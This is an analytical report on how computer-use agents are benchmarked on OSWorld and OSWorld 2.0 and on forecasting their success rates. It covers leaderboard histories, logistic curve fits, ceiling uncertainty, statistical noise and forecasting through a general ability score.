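# Forecasting the success rates of computer-use agents, and whether benchmark progress extrapolates

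## How computer-use agents are tested, and how their scores rose from 2024 to 2026

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It looks at a screenshot, then clicks, types or runs a short piece of code, and repeats this until it judges the task done. Because it uses the same windows and menus as a person, it can in principle use any program a person can, including old office software that has no interface for other programs. Several companies now sell such agents for everyday work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex among the commercial systems.

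Researchers test computer-use agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The main measure is the success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes in full. On OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, the best single model's success rate rose from about one in eight in April 2024 to about seven in eight in August 2026. Forecasting future scores requires knowing what counts as a completed task and which version of the benchmark was used.

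### The loop, the virtual machine and the checking script

In one task that Yuan and colleagues built, a user wants to submit a travel reimbursement claim in ExpenseFlow, an old-fashioned expenses portal. Before the agent starts, a setup script starts a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and opens the portal's guidelines. Receipts and e-tickets are in an email inbox, travel charges are in an online bank account, and an earlier expense report contains the employee details that the new form requires.

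The harness, the software around the model, then takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model replies with an action, such as a click at particular screen coordinates. The harness carries out the action in the virtual machine and sends back a new screenshot. This cycle repeats, and each round is one step. Yuan and colleagues pause for three seconds after every action to let the screen settle, and stop a run after 500 steps. In these tests, Claude models act through Anthropic's own computer-use tool, while the other models write short Python commands that move the mouse and press the keys. Some models can also send several actions in one step. When the testers allowed this, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 482 tool calls in 103 steps per task.

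The agent sees the screen only as a series of screenshots. If something moves between the screenshot and the click, the click lands in the wrong place. A few tasks test this, including one with a moving pop-up on a hotel-booking page. The agent also doesn't have to use the graphical interface. In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct file edits and other programmatic methods, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between programmatic methods and the graphical interface.

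When the agent reports that it has finished, or runs out of steps, a script checks the files, application settings and website records against what the task required. The script scores only the result, so an agent that fills in a claim form field by field gets the same mark as one that finds a quicker way to submit the same claim. This makes the scoring repeatable and spares testers the work of judging hundreds of screenshots.

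It also means that a score is only as reliable as the script's checks. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a script that checks only the waypoints would also accept a driving route. A rigid script can also reject a correct answer because of a harmless difference in formatting. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) proposes scoring the agent's intermediate steps as well. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it and 83.4% on OSWorld itself. The scores in the rest of this section all come from end-state checks.

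### OSWorld: two-minute tasks

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024 with partners at Salesforce Research, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Waterloo. According to its project page, the benchmark has 369 tasks drawn from real uses of web and desktop applications. Eight depend on Google Drive and can fail to start when a network address changes, so XLANG Lab allows testers to leave them out and report on 361. The tasks use ordinary software, such as the LibreOffice suite, the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program, an image editor and a media player. The requests are also ordinary, on the scale of duplicating the last two slides of a presentation.

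These tasks are small. The median one takes a person about two minutes and an agent roughly 30 steps, and most stay inside one application. A task passes if its final state is right and fails otherwise, which is reasonable for a job with so few parts.

When OSWorld launched, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. The models failed mostly because they couldn't find the right spot to click or didn't know how the software worked. The human testers were college students, so their score reflects competent computer users rather than specialists in each program. Developers now want to beat that score, but it is not an upper limit, since an agent can pass tasks that the students failed. It also predates July 2025, when XLANG Lab made general repairs to the benchmark after collecting about 300 reported issues, and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified.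 Comparing an agent's score on the repaired tasks with the students' score on the originals is therefore rough at best.

### OSWorld 2.0: workflows of an hour or more

By mid-2026 the leading agents were close to solving all of OSWorld's short tasks, so XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a successor, OSWorld 2.0. It uses the same platform but is a separate benchmark with new tasks, and its scores do not continue the original series. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one of its 108 workflows, about 48 times as long as an original OSWorld task, and 69.6% of the workflows take more than an hour.

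The tasks are longer because they connect several pieces of work, not because they repeat steps. In the ExpenseFlow claim, the agent has to find the right amount among untidy receipts, match orders in the inbox to charges at the bank, and get an employee's details from the earlier report because the request doesn't include them. While the agent works, a new email can arrive that changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should then stop and ask the user. The designers simulate the user with a language model that answers questions but is given only a limited set of facts about the task.

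Yuan and colleagues tagged each of the 108 workflows with the difficulties it contains. Of these, 46 require combining several sources, 43 depend on information that the request leaves unstated, and 45 require precision on the screen, as in rebuilding a part in a computer-aided design program. Only ten change while the agent is working, and only six require it to ask the user something. To keep conditions the same for every run, the designers host their own 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, instead of sending agents to live sites that change their layout or block automated visitors.

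A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks. They learned each program from tutorials and documentation, then devised workflows from online discussions and their own work experience. Interviews with practitioners also produced good candidates but were too expensive to do in quantity. Two other annotators completed each task to confirm that it was solvable and that the marking covered the main work. The designers then ran leading agents on each task and examined the agents' behavior for loopholes.

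A single pass or fail is a poor measure of performance on a job this long, because an agent that does nothing gets the same zero as one that forgets a final check. The marking script therefore tests an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints it passes. An agent that passes all but one checkpoint on every task would have a partial score well above 90% and a binary accuracy of zero. Most checkpoints are fixed tests of files and records. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an edited picture looks as the user wanted, and these judgments account for 11.53% of the total score.

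### The record on the short tasks

OSWorld-Verified has an official leaderboard. Its entries are stronger evidence than an ordinary press release because XLANG Lab either runs the agent itself or, if it trusts the institution, gets full logs of the team's own run. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official workbook up to 7 August 2026, with the date, step limit and type of each system.

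The type of system matters when interpreting any trend in scores. XLANG Lab divides single models into general models, which can do many things besides operating a computer, and specialised models, which are trained only for that. An agent framework combines one or more models in a larger program, often with one model planning and another locating things on the screen. A framework can raise a score substantially without a new model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside a framework from the company Pointer that could also run code.

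The leaderboard's entries begin in July 2025, more than a year after the launch, so earlier scores have to come from other sources. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14.9%, and LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* lists the same model at 22.0%. LLM Stats collects developers' own figures, so these two scores are weaker evidence than the later ones.

| Date | Version | Score and metric | System | Kind of system | Source |
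|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | OSWorld | 12.24%, binary | Best model at launch | Single model | XLANG Lab |
| Late 2024 | OSWorld | 22.0%, binary | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extended setting | Single model | LLM Stats |
| 28 July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | 43.9%, binary | Claude Sonnet 4, 50 steps | Single model | Yutori |
| 28 July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | 53.1%, binary | GTA1 with OpenAI's o3 | Framework | Yutori |
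| 4 August 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | 60.8%, binary | CoACT-1, 150 steps | Framework | Yutori |
| 31 October 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | 62.9%, binary | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single model | Yutori |
| 11 December 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | 72.6%, binary | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts per task | Framework | Yutori |
| 8 March 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 72.1%, binary | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single model | Yutori |
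| 20 April 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 80.4%, binary | Holo3-35B-A3B | Single model, specialised | Yutori |
| 21 May 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.6%, binary | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Framework | Yutori |
| June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.5%, binary | Claude Opus 4.8 | Single model | Yuan and colleagues |
| 25 July 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 90.2%, binary | Intelligence Indeed Agent | Framework | Yutori |
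| 1 August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0%, binary | Claude Fable 5 | Single model | Yutori |

Systems with no step limit listed on the leaderboard had 100 steps per task. In the rows for single models, scores rose 42 percentage points between July 2025 and August 2026. Frameworks gained 37 points over the same period from a higher start. A forecaster who took the best score at each date regardless of type would combine the two series, and part of the resulting curve would reflect who submitted a framework that month.

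The date when agents passed the human baseline of 72.36% on OSWorld depends on which systems are counted. Agent S3 scored 72.6% on 11 December 2025, but it made ten attempts at each task and then chose among them. A version limited to one attempt scored 66.0%. On the official board, no single model passed the baseline until 20 April 2026, when Holo3 and Kimi K2.6 both did. The two dates are more than four months apart, and the human figure is itself open to doubt.

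Dates on the leaderboard also record when a system was entered, which can be well after the capability first appeared. Dozens of systems are dated 28 July 2025, the day XLANG Lab relaunched the test, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February of that year. In June 2026 R&D World (2026), a trade publication, compiled the laboratories' own results and listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%, Fable 5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. The best single model on the official board at that time was still Holo3, at 80.4%. A curve fitted to the official entries alone would place the 85% mark about two months too late.

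The laboratories' figures agree with the official ones where both exist. Anthropic's 85.0% for Fable 5 is one point below the leaderboard's 86.0%, a gap that could easily be chance. If the 361 tasks are treated as a random sample of similar tasks, a score near 86% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Most of the top entries also come from a single run. The rise over two years is far too large to be chance, but the order of the leading models is much less certain.

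### The reset on the long workflows

In June 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested then-current models on OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the short tasks, did best. It finished 20.6% of the workflows and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 finished 13.0%. The strongest of the three Chinese models tested, a group that included Moonshot AI's Kimi, finished 4.6%.

Scores then rose quickly, though each developer measured them somewhat differently. The benchmark's makers released a new version of the tasks in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, uses that version with later corrections, some of which Anthropic proposed, and averages five runs. Anthropic warns against comparing the results directly with earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch announcement for that model, gives only partial scores, and only for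 the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Snorkel AI, which publishes the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, helped to build the benchmark. Every system in the table below is a single model.

| Date | Task release | Binary | Partial | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | June | 13.0% | 49.5% | GPT-5.5 | Yuan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | June | 20.6% | 54.8% | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues |
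| September 2026 | August, corrected | 36.1% | 72.9% | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | August, corrected | 39.6% | 75.4% | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | August, corrected | 41.7% | 77.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | August, offline subset | None given | 65.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | August, offline subset | None given | 70.2% | Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI |
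| September 2026 | August, offline subset | None given | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| Listed on 5 December 2026 | Not stated | 44.33% | 77.67% | Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI |

The highest binary score in the table, 44.33%, is the hardest to interpret. Snorkel AI's board has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.43%, and Snorkel AI does not explain the difference there. The 44.33% also cannot come from a single complete run of the 108 tasks, because 47 successes make 43.5% and 48 make 44.4%. It must come from an average or from a smaller set of tasks. Anthropic reports 39.6% for the model, which is between the two entries.

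Like Claude Opus 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has two different reported scores. Its binary score is 39.25% on Snorkel AI's board, but Steel.dev, a software vendor that tracks benchmark results, records 32.0% from Meta's launch materials. These gaps of seven to thirteen points between scores for the same model are several times larger than the two points that separate Fable 5.1 from Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests. The best binary score probably rose substantially after June, by 11 to 24 points if the two Opus 5 scores are used as bounds, though changes to the tasks may account for some of the rise. Snorkel's board also has no entries for OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Fable models, so the best score any model could achieve in December could well be higher than the top score listed.

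The partial scores for the offline subset are easier to compare, since they share a release and a set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% was still ahead of the later entries that Steel.dev lists, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 70.5%. Without a binary score for Astra, though, we can't tell how many of the workflows it finishes, because agents with similar partial scores can have different binary ones. Steel.dev lists Simular's agent Sai with a partial score of 73.0%, about level with Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, but Sai's binary score of 28.25% is eight points below Fable 5's.

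### Three different things to forecast

The question "how good will computer-use agents be in a year?" can be about their performance on the same test, on a harder test, or on work outside any test.

A forecast for the same test predicts the best system's score on a benchmark such as OSWorld-Verified at a later date. This kind of forecast has the most evidence behind it, with dozens of dated entries under one set of rules, but it also has the least left to predict. In August 2026, single models had 14 points left to gain and frameworks fewer than ten, and some of those points may be out of reach because the remaining tasks are broken or wrongly marked.

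Forecasting scores on a harder test is a different kind of problem, because the test may have no scores yet or may not exist. In May 2026, a forecaster who knew every OSWorld-Verified result to date could reasonably have predicted that the next Claude model would score in the low or mid 80s, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%. But the forecaster could not have predicted from those results alone that the same model would complete a fifth of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0. That forecast requires an estimate of how the difficulty of the new tasks compares with that of the old ones, based on how long each set takes people, models' results on other tests, or an expert's guess.

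Neither benchmark measures what share of the jobs people now do at a computer an agent will complete to a standard that someone would accept and pay for, because neither samples those jobs at random. The OSWorld 2.0 team wanted realistic tasks, but they also needed tasks that a script could mark, so they dropped a task when they could neither pin down the acceptable answers nor tighten the instruction. Plenty of office work would fail that filter. In December 2026 the best agents scored 98% on 52 office tasks in a browser, according to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), while the best recorded systems still left more than half of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows unfinished. An employer deciding whether to give a job to an agent has to judge which of those two sets of tasks it resembles, and a trend line for either set cannot show that.

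## Fitting a curve to past scores

The simplest way to forecast the best score on a benchmark is to plot past records against time, draw a curve through them and extend it. This method needs only dates and scores, so it suits forecasts for the same benchmark, where both are plentiful. It is also a baseline for more elaborate methods, which should predict better to justify the extra data they need.

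### From records to a date

The forecaster first discards most of the data, keeping only the frontier, the best score reached by each date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who tested ways of forecasting language models' scores, keep a model only if no earlier model scored higher. The frontier depends on which systems are counted. Kimi K2.5 scored 63.3% on OSWorld-Verified in January 2026, a record for single models on the official board, but it is excluded if frameworks are counted, because one had already reached 72.6%.

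The next step is to choose a curve. Let t be the number of months since the first record and y the success rate as a fraction between 0 and 1. Three common choices are:

- Straight line: y = a + bt
- Logistic curve: y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))
- Logistic curve with a ceiling c: y = c / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

In each formula, a sets the starting level, b sets the speed, and exp is the exponential function. The straight line adds the same number of points every month and eventually passes 100%, which no agent can do. The S-shaped logistic curve climbs slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again as it nears 100%. This shape is a reasonable guess for a benchmark whose tasks vary in difficulty, since an improving agent might solve a few easy tasks first, then the large middle group, then the hardest ones. The third curve has the same shape but levels off at c instead of 100%, for instance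 because some tasks are broken.

The logistic curve is easier to work with in log-odds. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, and OSWorld's first best score of 12.24% has −1.97. On this scale the logistic curve becomes a straight line, a + bt, so choosing it means assuming that agents gain the same log-odds every month. The same gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near 100%. Going from 50% to 60% takes a gain of 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% takes 0.75. For the capped curve, ln(y / (c − y)) rises in a straight line instead.

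With many records, a computer finds the values of a and b that best fit them, usually by minimising the squared gaps between the curve and the recorded scores. The forecaster can then calculate the score y for a future date t, or the date for a given score. For the logistic curve, t = (ln(y / (1 − y)) − a) / b.

### A worked fit to OSWorld

The following calculation, made for this report, uses two record scores to show the steps. The first is 12.24%, from OSWorld's launch in April 2024. The second is 42.5%, scored by ByteDance's model UI-TARS 1.5, and is the highest score on *Computer Use on OSWorld (test)*, a list compiled by the benchmark aggregator Wizwand. The calculation treats 42.5% as the record in June 2025, 14 months after the first.

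The straight line rises 30.26 points in 14 months, or 2.16 points a month. The logistic curve rises from −1.97 to −0.30 in log-odds, or 0.119 a month. Its forecast for December 2025, 20 months after the start, is −1.97 + 20 × 0.119 = 0.41, or 60.2%. The capped version uses a ceiling of 90% because Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. The last column of the table gives the month in which each curve reaches 72.36%, the human testers' score.

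| | December 2025 | August 2026 | Reaches 72.36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 55.5% | 72.8% | August 2026 |
| Logistic | 60.2% | 79.7% | May 2026 |
| Logistic, 90% ceiling | 58.8% | 75.2% | June 2026 |
| Actual, best single model on the official board | 62.9% | 86.0% | April 2026 |
| Actual, best system of any kind on the official board | 72.6% | 90.2% | December 2025 |

All three forecasts were too low at both dates. Both fitted scores belong to single models, so the best single model is the fairer comparison. The logistic curve came closest to its score, missing by 2.7 points in December and 6.3 in August, while the line missed by 7.4 and 13.2. The capped curve was in between, and its cap was too low, since a framework had already passed 90% in July 2026. Assuming no change would have been much worse than extending a curve, missing the best single model's August score by 43.5 points.

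The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of curve. When the outcome is the best score from any kind of system, the logistic curve missed by 12.4 points in December and 10.5 in August. Steel.dev also lists developers' own figures, including 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 76.26% for OSAgent in October. The December outcome could be from 62.9% to 76.3%, depending on which scores count. That 13-point range is almost three times the gap between the highest and lowest of the three forecasts.

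The forecasts also depend on the date given to each record. Wizwand lists UI-TARS 1.5 under May 2025, and moving the second record back one month makes every curve steeper. The logistic forecast for August 2026 rises from 79.7% to 83.5%, and the linear forecast from 72.8% to 77.4%.

The best single model's score rose 30.3 points (1.67 in log-odds) from April 2024 to June 2025, and 43.5 points (2.12 in log-odds) over the next 14 months, to August 2026. Progress therefore sped up on both scales, whereas the line assumes a steady gain in points and the logistic curve assumes a steady gain in log-odds. Some of the speed-up may come from changes to the test, because XLANG Lab revised most of the tasks in July 2025, after both fitted scores and before both outcomes.

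This example illustrates the method but is not a serious fit. Each curve has two adjustable numbers and only two points to match, so it passes through both exactly, leaving no gaps from which to judge whether the shape is right or how large the error might be. A serious fit would use many records from one version of the test, all with the same step limit and kind of system. The forecaster would give a range instead of a single number and hold back the latest records to check it. Two outcomes from one benchmark also don't establish that the logistic curve is the best of the three.

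### Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling

The 90% ceiling in the example came from inspecting the tasks. It could not have been derived from the scores, because curves with other ceilings pass through the same two records. A ceiling of 60% gives a forecast of 57.5% for August 2026, and a ceiling of 75% gives 67%. In June 2025, a 75% ceiling might have looked sensible because it is just above the human score.

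More early records would have helped very little, because scores give little evidence about the ceiling until most of the climb is over. At a score of y, a logistic curve rises at a rate of b × y × (1 − y/c), so the ceiling c affects the rate only through the last factor. When the score is 12.24%, that factor is 0.88 for a ceiling of 100% and 0.86 for a ceiling of 90%, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. When the score is 80%, the factors are 0.20 and 0.11.

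In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct a family of S-curves that grow identically until they reach half of their ceiling and only then bend, so no amount of data from the lower half, even without noise, can distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. They also fitted logistic curves repeatedly to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded. The estimated turning point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Forecasters who fit S-curves to a growing trend therefore tend to conclude that it is starting to slow around the time of the forecast. They cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, less than a tenth of the number recorded by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

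Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found the same weakness in a small numerical experiment. The fitting procedure may fail or return very wide error estimates when all the data come from before the turning point. A few points spread over the whole curve give a better estimate of it than many points at one end.

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and METR fits an exponential curve to them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. It has seen no slowdown, and when only the early part of a logistic curve is fitted, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes".

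Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. Their curve matched the past far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The comparison favoured the S-curve, as they acknowledge, because they had fitted it by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted the logarithms. Their method gives the few longest horizons most of the weight. They also tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it, and they offered the plateau as a plausible alternative to continued growth, not as a firm forecast.

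The next model released did not fit the curve, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) later re-estimated the horizons with other statistical models and did not dispute the exponential trend, which by then extended to May 2026. They stress that the trend is purely empirical. A model's release date is not used to estimate its horizon, so the calculation neither assumes exponential growth nor explains it.

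One failed S-curve does not prove that the exponential will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, fits four curves to the horizons and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Three of the curves have no ceiling, and their average dates for reaching a one-month horizon range from November 2027 to September 2028. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches a one-month horizon.

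Success rates are easier to forecast than horizons in one respect, because they cannot exceed 100%. Sandberg and colleagues note that a known ceiling leaves one fewer number to estimate. After July 2026, the ceiling on OSWorld-Verified had to be between 90.2% and 100%, so a wrong guess about it can add only a limited error to a forecast of the score. A wrong guess matters more for a forecast of when, or whether, agents will reach 95%. On OSWorld 2.0, the best recorded system finishes fewer than half of the workflows, and the scores so far are compatible with a ceiling of 60% or one close to 100%.

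A test also can't distinguish between models when it is far too hard for them, because they all score near zero. This is a problem for long-run extrapolation, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to solve by combining many tests. A curve fitted to a single benchmark can use only scores from the period when its tasks were neither too hard nor too easy for the leading models.

### Noise, record scores and release dates

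If a benchmark's tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. A score of 72% on OSWorld's 361 tasks has a margin of ±4.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% on the 108 workflows of OSWorld 2.0 has a margin of ±7.6 points, so its success rate on workflows of this kind could be anywhere from 13% to 28%. Halving the margin would take four times as many workflows.

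Those margins apply to claims about other tasks of the same kind. A forecast for the same test is less noisy, because the tasks stay fixed and only the agent's behavior varies between runs. Yutori lists a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs for one version of Agent S3 that scored 62.6%, while the formula would give 2.5 points. Agents probably pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, so the total varies less than it would if every task had the same chance of success.

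Extrapolation magnifies noise in the scores. In the worked example, the line's forecast for August 2026 equals twice the second score minus the first, so a two-point error in the second score becomes a four-point error in the forecast. If run-to-run noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for each score, the forecast would have a 95% margin of ±6.6 points, not counting uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

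Keeping only the record scores adds a bias, since a record may be partly luck. Suppose ten equally good agents each take the test once, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will on average be about 2.3 points above the agents' true level. The expected excess grows with the number of entrants, so a leaderboard that attracts more of them over time can show some progress even if no agent improves. METR (2026) similarly sees little sense in caring whether a model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

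Changing the harness can affect a score more than chance does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on the official board and 78.5% in Anthropic's own later test, which used a revised harness. A forecaster who used the first figure for March 2026 and the second for June would record about six points of progress even though the model had not changed.

Finally, capabilities reach the public when a company releases a model, so records rise in steps. On Yutori's copy of the official board, the record for single models that work through the screen alone was 62.9% at the end of October 2025 and had risen only 0.4 points by early March 2026. It then jumped 8.8 points on 8 March and another 8.3 on 20 April. It gained 0.3 points over the next eleven weeks and jumped 5.3 on 1 August. Some of these dates reflect a model's late entry on the board, as with Claude Fable 5.

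In late February 2026, a forecaster looking at the last four months of this series would have seen a plateau, but two months later would have seen a rise of 17.5 points in less than six months. A longer series smooths out the steps, but a forecast for a particular month can still be wrong by five to nine points if a release comes a few weeks early or late.

### Published tests of direct extrapolation

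In an earlier phase of this work, David Owen's 2024 study of benchmark predictability used training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, to predict language models' scores. His results are part of the evidence that performance rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. He also adjusted for models that developers train for longer than is efficient so that they are cheaper to run. The approach is hard to apply to today's leading agents because most developers no longer publish the compute they use. It also leaves out computation used while the model works on a task.

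Pimpale and colleagues tested direct extrapolation from compute, with Owen's adjustment, and from release date. They divided 38 language models with scores on six text benchmarks into four groups by date, fitted logistic curves to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of frontier models in the next one. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 11.9 points for compute and 12.5 for release date. Each group had few frontier models to test the predictions on, so the small difference between the two errors means little. Errors were smaller when they used release date to predict a general ability score and then used that score to predict benchmark scores.

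The errors in the worked OSWorld example are similar in size. Over its two dates, the root-mean-square error against the best single model ranges from 4.9 points for the logistic curve to 10.7 for the line. Against the best system of any kind, it ranges from 11.5 to 17.3. Pimpale and colleagues studied question-answering and reasoning tests, and the example covers only one agent benchmark, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Still, someone who extends a frontier curve by a year has no good reason to claim an error of only two or three points.

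A newer test reports much smaller errors, but it measures something different. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the score attainable with a given amount of training compute. They fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores instead of the maximum, to reduce the influence of outliers. Then they checked whether 98% of the models released in the next period scored below the curve. On four of six text benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%.

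That two-point error is in the share of models that fall below the curve, and the scores themselves could be off by more. If 96% of new models fall below the curve instead of the intended 98%, twice as many have beaten it. The test also looked only about three months ahead each time and stayed within the range of compute that the fitted models covered, so it did not test extrapolation to larger models. The most useful result for forecasters is the exception, a set of hard mathematics problems on which later models beat the curve at the same compute and the attainable score kept rising. A ceiling estimated from the earlier models would have been too low.

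Direct extrapolation also has to account for scores approaching the highest a test allows. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. They check whether the gap between the best and fifth-best scores is large relative to the statistical noise. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are indistinguishable and also near the maximum score. If the top models are similarly close at a lower level, they call it stagnated, since a new kind of model may separate them again. The distinction is difficult in practice because reliable estimates of the maximum achievable score are rare, and their index uses the best score so far instead.

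Even among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more test items tended to be less saturated, as expected if small tests cannot detect small differences. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

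The count of 29 depends heavily on how the study measures noise. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of test items with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. They therefore treat a benchmark with 361 items as if it had 19. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category.

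Their sample excludes OSWorld because it uses images, but their formula can still be applied to it. In August 2026, the top five single models working through the screen alone scored between 75.2% and 86.0% on OSWorld. Under the square-root rule, the gap between first and fifth is less than one standard error, too small to tell the two models apart. The saturation index is 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they would class as moderate. If all 361 tasks are counted, the same gap is about 3.7 standard errors, so the best model is clearly ahead of the fifth-best, and the index is practically zero.

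## Predicting through a general ability score

The top models on a computer-use benchmark also have scores on dozens of other tests, in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Two-step forecasting uses those scores to give each model one number for its general ability. The forecaster draws a straight line through the best models' ability against their release dates and extends it to the date in question. A logistic curve then converts the predicted ability into a success rate on the target benchmark.

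Let t be the release date, z the ability score and y the success rate as a fraction:

- Line: z = ct + d
- Curve: y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ez + f)))

Putting the line into the curve gives y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ect + ed + f))), which is also a logistic curve in time. The method therefore assumes the same shape of progress as a plain logistic fit and differs only in the data used to estimate the parameters. The line is fitted to a long history of results across many tests, and the curve is fitted to every model that has taken the target benchmark, including weak ones that never held the top score, so a single lucky score moves the forecast less.

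A general ability score helps predict success at computer use only if models' skills rise together. If models that are better at mathematics and coding are usually better at filling in an expense form too, their mathematics and coding scores help predict how well they will do on the form. If the skills advance separately, those scores add noise to the prediction.

### Principal components and Elo ratings

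One way to compute the ability score is to put the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and apply principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component, which serves as the score. When models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, every benchmark gets a positive weight and the score captures much of the variation in the table.

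Pimpale and colleagues took the idea from a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto on observational scaling laws, which relate the scores of existing models to training compute through a few such components. In that paper, the first component explained about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. The relationship between compute and ability differs between model families, so a forecaster has to test some members of a new family first. Forecasts based on this relationship also leave out improvements in training methods from one family to the next, so they would underestimate future scores. Release date reflects both better methods and more compute, though it doesn't explain either.

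The other ability score is the Elo rating, borrowed from chess. It is calculated from votes on the website Chatbot Arena, where people see two models' answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The higher-rated model's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where gap is the difference between the two ratings, so a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time. Elo has no ceiling, whereas a principal component stops rising once its benchmarks are saturated. But ratings are comparable only within the pool of models that produced them, and they reflect which answers people prefer, which may have little to do with how well an agent uses a computer.

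### The backtest on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues ran the backtest from the last section on six ways of predicting a benchmark score, two direct and four through an ability score. They excluded the target benchmark when calculating the principal component, and used only scores available at the time. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
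|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

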